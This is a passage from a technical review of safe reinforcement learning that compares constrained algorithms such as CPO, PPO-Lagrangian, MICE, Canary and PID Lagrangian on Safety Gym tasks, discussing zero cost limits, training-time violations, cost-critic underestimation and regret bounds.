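A simple response to violations is to tighten the limit. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested this in Safety Gym for the case where no violation is acceptable. With a limit of 0.5, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian brought the average cost down to 0.5. With a limit of zero, neither reached zero, even after training had settled. The cost oscillated around the limit, so the researchers lowered the limit to −0.1 and then to −1.0.

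CPO came close to zero violation with a limit of −0.1 and reached it with a limit of −1.0, but lost a large part of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

Costs in Safety Gym are never negative, so no policy can satisfy a negative limit. With such a limit, CPO treats every policy as infeasible and, according to He and colleagues, bases each update only on the constraint. In PPO-Lagrangian, the limit affects only how fast the penalty grows, which depends on the gap between cost and limit. If the measured cost is 2, lowering the limit from 0 to −0.1 widens the gap from 2 to 2.1, so the penalty hardly changes.

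This explanation fits the smaller margin better than the larger one. When the limit is unreachable, the penalty keeps growing, so a longer run or a faster-growing penalty might well have shown an effect. The experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary margins, because a company that lowers its working limit from 25 to 13 still leaves many policies feasible, and CPO can keep optimizing reward among them.

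He and colleagues then changed the cost itself. They first assigned a cost to every step that brought the robot closer to an obstacle. CPO then reached zero violation quickly but with poor reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came near zero with satisfactory reward. Next they ran an evolutionary search over small networks that add an extra cost to the original one. Each generation had 50 candidates and took 100 training runs, because they trained both algorithms on every candidate. With the cost function they found, the final policies had zero violation in all the environments they tested and about as much reward as before. However, the search repeatedly trains unsafe policies, so it only makes sense in a simulator.

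### A limit of zero on newer tasks

Most comparisons since 2023 use Safety Gymnasium, a maintained extension of Safety Gym with more robots, tasks and algorithms. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses seven of its tasks, with a cost limit of zero, five seeds and 20 million steps per run. Besides average cost, it reports the share of episodes with no cost, which is closer to what most people mean by safe.

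The paper's algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve a fixed share (75% in the main experiments) of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. The table compares it with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

| Task | Zero-cost episodes: CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SB-TRPO | Reward: CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
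| Car Circle | 99% | 86% | 99% | 0.96 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Point Push | 77% | 59% | 79% | −1.6 | −0.47 | 0.43 |
| Car Push | 93% | 65% | 71% | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.53 |
| Point Goal | 86% | 47% | 68% | −1.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Car Goal | 82% | 45% | 66% | −0.89 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 58% | 100% | 880 | 890 | 860 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 99% | 57% | 98% | −3.8 | 40 | 49 |

CPO had more zero-cost episodes than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks, the reverse of the Safety Gym ranking, but it earned negative reward on five of them. The *AutoCost* result suggests that this is because CPO hardly ever has a feasible policy to work from when the limit is zero, so it spends much of its time in recovery. Wagner and colleagues checked this by measuring the angle between CPO's updates and the direction that increases reward fastest. The angles were mostly around 90 degrees or more, so the updates left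 reward unchanged or reduced it. Which of the two algorithms is safer therefore depends on the cost limit, and the Safety Gym ranking at a limit of 25 does not carry over to a limit of zero.

Costs were also spread unevenly across episodes. On Point Goal, CPO's mean cost was 9.3, far below the usual limit of 25. But 86% of episodes had no cost, so the remaining 14% must have averaged about 66.

No algorithm came close to perfect safety on the push and goal tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the algorithms share the same problems, particularly rare cost signals and noise in gradients estimated from finite samples, and they recommend adding safeguards when a policy is deployed. They prove that an idealized version of SB-TRPO converges to zero cost in finite problems if a zero-cost policy exists, but the proof doesn't cover the program they run, which has only estimated gradients.

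They also tried the other algorithms with a cost limit of 15. On the easier tasks, costs rose to the limit even though reward barely improved.

### Violations before the final policy

Wagner and colleagues evaluate only the trained policy, and they assume training happens where violations do no harm. For a company that trains with real vans, violations during training matter as much as the result.

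*CSPO* reports experiments on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps per run. Its algorithm, also called CSPO, is a Lagrangian method with an extra correction that acts only while the cost is over the limit. The correction takes larger steps where the cost is less sensitive to changes in the policy. On the four navigation tasks, CPO ended with costs between 25.0 and 33.3, PPO-Lagrangian between 22.0 and 26.8, and CSPO between 23.4 and 24.4.

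Both CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit during training on every task. Each run has 500 epochs of 20,000 steps, and the measure of violation frequency excludes the first 30% of training, leaving 350 epochs. CSPO's cost was over the limit in 13 epochs on its best task and 123 on its worst, while PPO-Lagrangian's was over in 28 to 214. If these counts refer to the 350 epochs, as they appear to, CSPO was over the limit 4% to 35% of the time and PPO-Lagrangian 8% to 61%. CSPO's worst task was running with a four-legged robot. Its final cost there was 24.5, which is within the limit, so a test of only the final policy would not have detected the violations during training.

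Some of these violations may be noise. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, as assumed for the vans, the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 9. A policy with a constant true cost of 24 would then appear to violate the limit in about 45% of epochs. On the Car Goal task, CSPO ended with a cost of 24.0 and had violations in 117 epochs, or 33%, fewer than noise would produce by this calculation. So we can't conclude from the count alone that the true cost was ever over the limit.

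How long the violations lasted is more informative. If only independent noise pushed the estimates over the limit, a violation would last about two epochs on average. On Car Goal, CSPO took 4.2 epochs to get back under the limit and PPO-Lagrangian took 7.2. These longer violations suggest that the true cost exceeded the limit, unless the software smooths its cost estimates over several epochs. PPO-Lagrangian recovered most slowly on HalfCheetah, a running task, where it took an average of 26 epochs, or more than half a million steps.

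A newer benchmark, *CRAX* (2026), measures the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the cost limit, using ten seeds. On a task where a humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit, every algorithm satisfied the cost limit at the end of training, but all except one had exceeded it earlier. P3O, which adds a penalty for excess cost to its objective, had an average overshoot of more than 100% of the limit on that task. It also learned faster than the two Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, so a comparison of only final policies or learning speed would have made it look better by leaving out the overshoot.

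### What an average over seeds hides

Nearly all these figures are averages over a few training runs, but someone who trains a single policy to deploy gets one run, which may be very different from the average.

The SB-TRPO experiments contain a likely example. On Hopper Velocity, TRPO-Lagrangian's share of zero-cost episodes averaged 0.6 across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Three runs that were always safe and two that never were would produce these figures, and no run would then be close to the average.

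*CSPO* summarizes final costs with an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This is sensible for reward, where one outlier can distort a comparison, but in a safety test the outlier may matter most. For example, final costs of 20, 20, 20, 20 and 100 have an ordinary mean of 36 but an interquartile mean of 20.

Even with reporting of every seed, there would still be too few runs to rule out frequent serious violations. If one training run in ten ends in a serious violation, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will. After five clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 45%.

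Small differences between algorithms are also hard to trust. *Vision-Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version that adds signals from a vision-language model. On one driving task, with three seeds at each of two training lengths and 200 test episodes per run, the pooled mean cost was 36.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 34.7 with the added signals. But only four of the six matched pairs showed an improvement, and the paper concludes that there was no detectable effect.

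*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more careful procedure. For each of ten seeds, the researchers choose one saved policy based on ten-episode tests, then run it for 1,000 new episodes. Using new episodes avoids the optimizer's curse, and with a standard deviation of 40, running 1,000 of them would reduce the standard error to about 1.3. The paper reports averages, the lowest safety rate of any seed, and the largest violation in any episode. These results cover only the chosen policies, so violations during training need a separate record.

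### Counting consecutive unsafe steps

The cost rate is the same for fifty brief contacts with a hazard as for one contact that lasts fifty steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) argues that the long contact is usually worse, and that the program learns where the boundary lies from brief contacts. Existing benchmarks, including Safety Gym and GUARD (a benchmark for algorithms based on TRPO), report the cost rate for training, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

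Their alternative is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode in a batch, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They keep the largest value in each batch and average these values over a third of training, though in their experiments they average only the worst tenth of batches. A value of 0.5 means that the worst episode in those batches was unsafe for, on average, half its length without a break.

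Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms with three seeds. For the two that learn only from fresh data, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, the values mostly fell as training went on, so the longest violations tended to come early. The violation frequency in *CSPO* leaves out this early part of training.

EMCC can rank two algorithms in the opposite order from cost rate. On a circling task with a limit of 25, TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost rate of 0.17 and an EMCC of 0.58 in the last third of training. SAC-Lagrangian, which also learns from stored data, had a higher cost rate, 0.33, but a lower EMCC, 0.21. Eckel and colleagues treat the lower EMCC as a sign of safer exploration. But SAC-Lagrangian's final policy had an average cost of 182, about seven times the limit, and short unsafe stretches seem a weak reason to call that safe.

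Part of the difference may also come from how EMCC works. On this task, the algorithms that use only fresh data collected 20 episodes per batch, while those that use stored data collected one. The largest of 20 values tends to be higher than a single value, even if the episodes are equally safe. A fair comparison of the two kinds of algorithm on EMCC therefore requires equal batch sizes.

EMCC can also fall while a policy still exceeds its cost limit. On three of Eckel and colleagues' own test tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to take a short path straight through the forbidden region, which kept its EMCC low but left its final cost at about 9 against a limit of 5. They therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

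One of their results shows how much measures of the same run can differ. On the PointGoal1 task, CPO's cost rate over training was 0.01, or about 10 per episode, well below the limit of 25, but its final policies had an average cost of 42.6. This average comes from only ten test episodes per seed. The worse half of those episodes averaged 85.2, exactly twice the overall mean, so the better half had no cost. A few bad episodes could account for much of the gap, but the sample is too small to tell how much.

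A benchmark result shows how close an algorithm stayed to a given limit on particular simulated tasks. It doesn't guarantee anything about the next training run, since even an algorithm that fails often may show no failures in a handful of runs.

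## Cost estimates that run too low, and pessimistic corrections

In Safety Gym, CPO's predicted cost stayed within the limit while its true cost stayed above it. Gao and colleagues, in a 2025 ICML paper, attribute this to the cost critic. They report that cost critics underestimate cost throughout training, and they propose a correction called MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation). If they are right, an ordinary safety margin is not enough. A margin based on the spread of the data can cover random errors, but the spread does not show whether a critic is too low at every update.

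### How errors that average zero give a low estimate

Suppose a van can stop at place A, with a true future cost of 10 minutes, or at place B, with a true future cost of 12. The critic's estimate for each place is off by 3 minutes, up or down with equal probability, and the two errors are independent. This gives four equally likely cases:

| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
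| 13 | 15 | 13 |
| 13 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 15 | 7 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 |

The lower estimate averages 9 minutes, but the true cost of the lower-cost place is 10. This is the optimizer's curse applied to single actions. These errors add up in Q-learning, because its training target for one situation includes the lowest estimate for the next. With five such choices in a row, the estimate at the start is about 5 minutes too low on average.

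CPO and PID Lagrangian, a refined form of primal-dual training, never take a minimum of this kind. Both are actor-critic methods, in which the critic guides a second network, the actor, that represents the policy. Each update shifts the actor's probabilities only slightly, but even a slight shift can make the cost estimate too low. Suppose two stops both have a true cost of 10, the critic's estimates are 7 and 13, and the policy uses each stop half the time. The critic's average for this policy is 10, which is correct. If an update moves ten percentage points of probability to the stop with the lower estimate, the average falls to 9.4, while the true cost is still 10.

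Gao and colleagues take the general argument from TD3, a 2018 algorithm that deals with overestimated rewards. Imagine two small updates from the same policy, one that follows the slope of the true cost and produces policy P, and one that follows the slope of the critic's estimate and produces policy Q. Then

estimate for Q ≤ estimate for P ≤ true cost of P ≤ true cost of Q

The first and last steps hold because each update reduces its own version of the cost as fast as possible. The middle step assumes that the critic does not already overestimate P's cost. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that the critic's estimate minus the true cost is no greater for Q than for P.

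The argument also fits the tested algorithms only loosely. It concerns a critic that scores actions and a policy that directly follows the critic's gradient. In Gao and colleagues' program, the critic scores states, and the algorithm evaluates actions by combining the critic's predictions with recorded costs. The recorded costs should limit the underestimation, though an update can still favour actions that happened to go well in the latest batch.

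### Measuring the gap

To find out whether real critics are too low, Gao and colleagues compared the estimates in CPO and PID Lagrangian with an average of discounted costs over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. That is a good reference, because an average over so many episodes has little sampling error. The critics were consistently and significantly too low in the various environments. The paper plots the gaps over training but gives no figure for any environment, so the direction is better established than the size. (The critics predict discounted cost, so a small gap can matter. At a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps comes to about 2.5.)

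Selection among noisy estimates may not be the only reason for the gap. A newly initialized network usually predicts values near zero, and costs are never negative, so a cost critic tends to start too low. The critic also lags behind the policy, so when a robot learns to run faster and its cost rises, the critic needs time to catch up. In that case the rising cost causes the underestimate, rather than the underestimate causing the cost to rise.

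### A memory of unsafe states

MICE raises the cost near places where the previous policy got into trouble. It works as follows:

- It stores every state in which the previous policy incurred a cost, after compressing each one with a fixed random projection that roughly preserves distances.
- It compares each new state with the 10 nearest stored ones. A stored state at distance l contributes ξ/(l² + ξ), with ξ set to 0.001, and the square root of the sum is the intrinsic cost.
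- It multiplies the intrinsic cost by a factor β and adds the result to the real cost, both when it trains the critic and when it checks the limit.

Before normalization, the intrinsic cost is about 3.2 if all 10 neighbours are identical to the new state, about 0.95 if they are at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if they are at a distance of 1. The penalty therefore falls quickly with distance, and a danger that the previous policy never encountered adds nothing to it.

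The factor β is supposed to keep the critic from becoming too high instead. After the n-th update, the rule is

new β = γⁿ × (old β − α × bias / intrinsic cost), or zero if that is negative

where α is the learning rate and the bias is the critic's estimate minus the true cost. A low estimate therefore raises β and a high one lowers it. Since nobody knows the true cost, the program substitutes the discounted cost of sampled episodes, so the correction depends on noisy data as well.

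The term γⁿ makes the correction fade. With γ at 0.99, γⁿ is below 0.007 by the 500th update, so even a large measured bias then has little effect on β. Gao and colleagues need this fading to prove that the critic converges to the correct values. Their proof covers finite problems where the values are stored in a table and the program tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the unsafe ones. But estimation noise doesn't fade on the same schedule, and a policy near the cost limit could still benefit from some pessimism late in training.

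### What the experiments isolate

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with a cost limit of 25, six seeds and 10 million steps per run. They built one version on CPO and another on PID Lagrangian. They again present the results as curves, without a table of costs or rewards. By their account, MICE significantly reduced violations on the navigation tasks, with reward similar to or better than that of the other algorithms. On the running tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, matching Sauté and Simmer, two methods designed for zero violations, and it earned more reward than either. Its critic's error also moved close to zero.

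So the correction appears to work with little or no loss of reward. It is less clear whether it works by removing bias. CPO measures the current policy's cost directly from episodes and uses the critic to compare actions. If the critic's estimates are too low by 5 in every situation, the comparisons don't change, and neither does the gradient used for the update. The errors do harm only if they are uneven, with estimates further below the true cost in more dangerous situations. Gao and colleagues believe this happens, but the overall gap between estimated and true cost doesn't show whether the errors are uneven.

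Besides correcting the cost estimate, MICE tightens the limit and gives a warning before the robot reaches a hazard. The *AutoCost* experiments got CPO to zero violation by adding a cost near obstacles, without addressing critic bias, and much of MICE's success may come from the same effect.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. They conclude that MICE does not work through conservatism alone. But a constant adds the same cost in safe and unsafe places, so it cannot steer a robot away from the unsafe ones. The experiment therefore rules out uniform pessimism as the explanation for MICE's results, but pessimism concentrated on unsafe places could still explain them.

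The second, more informative experiment used two cost critics and took the higher estimate, whereas TD3 takes the lower of two value estimates. This reduced the bias on two navigation tasks but did not remove it, because the two networks' errors remained correlated. MICE had less bias and fewer violations, as expected if underestimating costs causes violations, though it also differs from the paired critics in its memory and its early warnings. A cleaner test would replace the critic's predictions in CPO with accurate costs from extra simulated episodes, add no penalty near hazards, and check whether the violations stop.

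### The error that the bound leaves out

MICE has a worst-case bound for each new policy:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d − I + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

This bound is CPO's Proposition 2 with an extra term, I, which is the new policy's expected total added cost. Gao and colleagues describe the bound as tighter than CPO's, and it is whenever I is positive. They attribute violations to errors in the critic, but their proof, like CPO's, assumes exact costs, advantages and updates, so the bound does not account for those errors.

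The extra term is also likely to be small. At the paper's settings, the last term is as loose as it is for CPO, while I shrinks with β. The proof also has a gap. The algorithm averages the added cost over states the old policy visits, but I refers to states the new policy visits, and the proof treats the two as equal. If the new policy goes near remembered dangers more often than the old one, the true tightening is smaller than I.

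### Training a critic to overestimate danger

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) builds the pessimism into the critic's training. Each episode either ends in failure, for instance because a walking robot falls, or does not, and the designer sets a limit χ on the probability of failure. An extra training term pushes the critic's estimates of this probability up for actions that the current policy would choose and down for actions that appear in the stored data. The two effects roughly cancel for familiar actions, but the estimate comes out high for an action that the policy favors but has hardly tried, so the pessimism is concentrated where data are scarce.

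The critic also filters actions as the robot moves. The program draws 100 actions from the policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is below the threshold. Choosing the lowest of 100 estimates is a strong form of the optimizer's curse again. If the actions were equally risky and the errors were independent and normal, the chosen action would look about 2.5 standard deviations safer than it is. Neighbouring actions share much of their error, so the real effect is smaller, but the overestimate trained into the critic still has to outweigh it.

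Their theorem allows for estimation error, which CPO's and MICE's do not. With high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the advantages. At a discount factor of 0.99, an overestimate of 0.001 lowers the bound by 0.1. If the critic underestimates the advantages by 0.001, Δ is negative and the bound rises by 0.1. The bound describes the problem fairly, but nobody can observe Δ during training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also write ζ as inversely proportional to the number of samples, whereas the error of an average is normally inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

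On simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with comparable or better reward. CPO also came close to zero failures, but later in training. Making the method more cautious by tightening its limit reduced failures but slowed learning of the task. Even with a limit of zero, quite a few failures occurred early on. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these mainly to the untrained critic's errors, which they say the theory cannot account for precisely. The critic also learns what failure is from examples, so some failures have to happen first.

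### Disagreement between critics and the upper end of the costs

Another approach is to train several critics and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues included such an ensemble in their comparison, and it too reached near-zero failures later than their own method. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a system that hands control to a separate safety policy when its critics predict danger. In a pole-balancing task, every mistake came after the handover, which had happened too late. In a typical failure, the critics disagreed widely beforehand, so their disagreement could have served as a warning. Results depended heavily on earlier training. One pretrained safety policy made no mistakes in three runs, while the worst made more than 25. Critics that learn from the same data can also agree on a wrong answer, as the correlated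 pair in the MICE experiments suggests.

A critic can also predict a range of possible costs instead of one average. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, pool the predictions of several such critics and drop the lowest. If two critics predict costs of 0, 2 and 10 and of 0, 4 and 14, the pooled average is 5. Dropping the two zeros raises it to 7.5. The designer chooses how many values to drop, and dropping more makes the policy more cautious whether or not the critics' estimates were too low.

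Their algorithm is off-policy, so it learns from stored data that earlier policies collected. A critic that underestimates cost is more dangerous there than in CPO, because the usual off-policy primal-dual method adjusts the Lagrange multiplier using the critic's cost estimate rather than a fresh average over episodes. If that estimate is 5 too low, the multiplier stops rising when the true cost is still 5 over the limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls such training highly susceptible to errors in the cost estimate. Li and colleagues add a rule that limits how far exploration may raise the cost. They acknowledge that the rule assumes accurate estimates and does not control the cost effectively when the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

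### Limiting the chance of a very bad episode

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces Canary, an algorithm that changes CPO's constraint to limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds ℓ, for example to 2%. Counting bad episodes is a poor way to estimate such a small probability. If 2% of van shifts are bad, a batch of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none. Conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes, is also hard to estimate because it depends on a handful of episodes.

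Canary uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, to which every episode contributes. Cantelli's inequality says that, if μ is below ℓ,

P(cost > ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

For the right side to be at most 2%, the limit must be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean. For a normal distribution, about 2 would be enough. The inequality requires a larger gap because it covers every distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

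The program has to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation, and Tangri and Calliess work out the resulting bias. The constraint subtracts the square of the mean. The square of a noisy average is too high on average, so the constraint looks easier to meet than it is. The average error is σ²/(εN) for N episodes, where ε is the permitted probability. For 30 van shifts with a standard deviation of 40, that is about 2,670, or 3.4% of the constraint's variance term of 78,400. This bias is small, but it is only an average. If bad shifts are rare and a batch contains none, the estimated mean and standard deviation can both be zero, and the policy passes the test.

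Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with other algorithms over 30 seeds per task, with a permitted probability of 2%. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery; in PointGoal, a robot avoids hazards; and in IcyLake, a program crosses a small grid. CVaR-CPO limits the conditional value at risk, and CPO, as used here, limits the measured share of bad episodes. The figures cover the second half of training.

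| Task | Algorithm | Episodes over the limit | Runs within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
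| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary had the fewest bad episodes on every task and the lowest reward of these three algorithms. On EcoAnt it earned 40% of CPO's reward and about 6% of unconstrained PPO's 1,321. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO was within 2% as often as Canary and earned more on average, but rewards varied too much between runs to be sure of the difference.

Canary did not meet its own constraint on EcoAnt or PointGoal. The estimated constraint remained violated in every run on these tasks, with the limit typically about 6 standard deviations above the mean on EcoAnt and 5 on PointGoal, instead of the required 7. Bad episodes were still rare because the pessimistic inequality requires a larger margin than these tasks need, which left room for the algorithm to miss its target. Assuming a normal distribution would have greatly underestimated the risk. Bad episodes were about two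 million times as frequent on EcoAnt, and 30,000 times as frequent on PointGoal, as a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation predicts.

Tangri and Calliess state that Canary's worst-case bounds, like CPO's, leave out errors in the estimated costs and advantages. Under MICE's theorem, a new policy exceeds the limit by at most the excess CPO permits minus the cost MICE adds. This bound holds only if the critic is exact, so it doesn't cover the underestimates that MICE is meant to correct.

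## Lagrangian methods: constraints met on average

CPO and related methods try to predict what an update will do, while Lagrangian methods measure the cost of the current policy and then correct the policy. Lagrangian methods are simple and popular, and in Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25, they stayed much closer to the limit than CPO did. Their guarantees mostly concern averages over all of training, which random noise affects little.

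### A price that trails the cost

A fixed penalty requires the company to know how many parcels a blocked minute is worth. Primal-dual training finds this number by trial. It introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, here a price in parcels per blocked minute, and trains the policy to maximize

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

After measuring the cost of the current policy π_k, the company changes the price:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η (J_C(π_k) − d))

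The algorithm then improves the policy a little using the new Lagrange multiplier, and repeats the process. The learning rate η sets how fast the multiplier changes. With η at 0.04, a policy with a cost of 30 raises the multiplier by 0.2.

The Lagrange multiplier is therefore a running total of past excesses, which makes it slow to adjust. Suppose the correct multiplier is one parcel per minute, which keeps the policy's cost constant. Otherwise, each update changes the cost by 4 minutes times the multiplier's distance from that value, raising the cost if the multiplier is too low and lowering it if the multiplier is too high. Training starts with a cost of 25 minutes and a multiplier of zero, and the company knows every expected cost exactly.

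| Update | Expected cost | New price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 35.2 | 1.24 |
| 9 | 24.2 | 1.98 |
| 13 | 14.9 | 0.68 |
| 17 | 26.6 | 0.06 |

At update 9 the cost is back within the limit, but the Lagrange multiplier has kept rising and is now about twice what it should be, so the cost keeps falling, to about 15. By the time the multiplier has come down, blocking the lane carries almost no penalty and the next overshoot begins. These swings never die out, even though there is no noise.

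Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this pattern from control engineering. An integral controller reacts only to the accumulated error, and a badly tuned one trails the quantity it controls by a quarter of a cycle. They saw oscillation, or overshoot with a slow recovery, in most of the Safety Gym environments.

They build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which training behaves like a weight on a spring. The gap between the cost and its limit pulls the policy back, and the curvature of the reward and cost functions acts as friction. In the van example, these functions have no curvature, so nothing damps the swings.

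Stooke and colleagues found that raising the multiplier's learning rate made the swings in cost shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but the reward fell because the multiplier now jumped between extremes. On a small simulated problem, Müller and colleagues found that a higher learning rate changed how often the cost swung, but not how far. The results probably differ because Müller and colleagues' learning rate speeds up the policy as well as the multiplier. In the van example, the size of the swings depends on the ratio of these two speeds, so doubling both barely changes it.

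### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the price, which turn the integral controller into a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative):

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The excess is the measured cost minus the limit, and the designer chooses the three constants. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary method. The proportional term responds to the present excess, so the multiplier starts to fall as soon as the cost does. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is still climbing towards the limit, and has no effect when the cost falls.

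In the van example, a K_P of 0.1 is enough to reduce the swings. The cost peaks at about 31 instead of 35, then dips to about 24 and settles near 25.

But the proportional term also passes noise directly into the price. With 30 shifts per update, the measured cost is typically off by 7.3 minutes. The ordinary method multiplies this error by 0.04, which moves the price by about 0.3. Adding the proportional term raises that factor to 0.14, so the price moves by about 1.0, which is as large as the correct price itself. To reduce this effect, Stooke and colleagues smooth the measurements behind the two new terms, but smoothing averages over past updates and so brings back some of the delay.

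In their experiments, the trade was worth making. They measured strong violation and averaged four runs per setting. Across four environments, the proportional term reduced violation at every multiplier learning rate below 0.1. On the one task where they plotted reward against violation, it achieved combinations of the two that the ordinary method could not. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on a task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons. They tuned the constants by hand. They also left a rigorous analysis to future work, so PID control adds no new safety theorem. The improvement may also depend on the task, since *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training even after considerable tuning.

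### Why the average comes out right

The price formula yields a short proof about the average. Each update raises the price by at least η times the excess (by more if the floor at zero applies). If the price starts at zero, adding up K updates gives

average excess ≤ final price / (η K)

In the van example, the multiplier never goes much above 2, so after 1,000 updates the average excess is at most about 0.05 minutes, even though about half of the policies are infeasible and some have a cost of 35.

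The company has only 30-shift averages to put in the formula, not exact costs, so the inequality applies to those averages. But the errors of fresh batches are as often positive as negative, and their average over 1,000 updates has a typical size of 7.3/√1000, or 0.23 minutes. Making all 1,000 policies feasible would have required a margin of about 28 minutes. A guarantee about the average therefore needs a much smaller margin against random noise. Averaging does not remove bias, however, such as that from a cost critic whose estimates are always too low.

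The published convergence proofs are more elaborate because they also cover reward. They show that the average over iterates, or a mixture policy made from them, approaches the best feasible performance. Müller and colleagues explain that the last iterate may keep circling the solution forever. Some older proofs cover the policy that training converges to, but Stooke and colleagues note that these proofs require the Lagrange multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Training may therefore pass through many infeasible policies before the penalty takes full effect.

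### Counting only the excesses

Suppose the iterates alternate between true costs of 30 and 20. The average violation is zero, but every second policy is infeasible. Strong violation is 2,500 minutes after 1,000 updates and 25,000 after 10,000. It grows in proportion to the number of updates, so more training does not make the typical policy safer.

To rule this out, a proof must show that strong violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) contains the first such proof for a Lagrangian method. The algorithm builds on the augmented Lagrangian, a classical method that also penalizes the square of the excess. Its strong violation grows roughly as √K, so four times as many episodes halve the average excess. Strong regret grows at the same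 rate. It is the total reward lost relative to the best feasible policy, with no credit for infeasible policies that earn more.

One drawback is that the algorithm needs a policy the designer already knows to be strictly safe. It is also less computationally efficient than primal-dual training, according to the 2024 follow-up, although the original paper describes it as efficient.

In that follow-up, Müller and colleagues keep the primal-dual loop and supply the missing friction. The policy earns a bonus for entropy, meaning for keeping its choices random, and the price forgets a small part of itself at every update:

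λ_{k+1} = (1 − ητ) λ_k + η (J_C(π_k) − d), kept between zero and a cap

The constant τ sets the strength of both effects. Both distort the problem, since the best policy with an entropy bonus differs from the best policy without one. The proof therefore uses a smaller τ for longer training runs, which weakens the friction. The resulting bound on strong violation grows as K^0.93, only slightly slower than K. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the bound on the average excess takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

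The theorem still implies that, for any fixed amount, such as 2 minutes, the share of episodes whose policy exceeds the limit by more than that amount goes to zero. The ordinary loop has no comparable guarantee.

The proof also accounts for estimation noise, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ in an environment that the algorithm has to learn. It covers only problems small enough to store in a table. To encourage exploration, the algorithm deliberately makes rarely tried actions look safer than the data suggest. (The conservative safety critic does the opposite.) Some early violations are therefore part of the design. Müller and colleagues point out that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid them, because it cannot know that an action is unsafe before anyone has tried it.

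Müller and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The ordinary loop kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran, while the regularized version settled down. The ordinary loop scored better when violations in some episodes could be canceled by slack in others, so which algorithm looks safer depends on the measure. The settings were chosen by hand because those in the theorem would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

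### Tightening the limit to cancel the error

If theory bounds the average excess by some small amount, a designer can lower the working limit by that amount. Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2023) do this in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* for a primal-dual method with natural policy gradients, which scale each step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour. They replace the limit d with d − κ and choose the safety margin κ to outweigh the errors from optimization and sampling.

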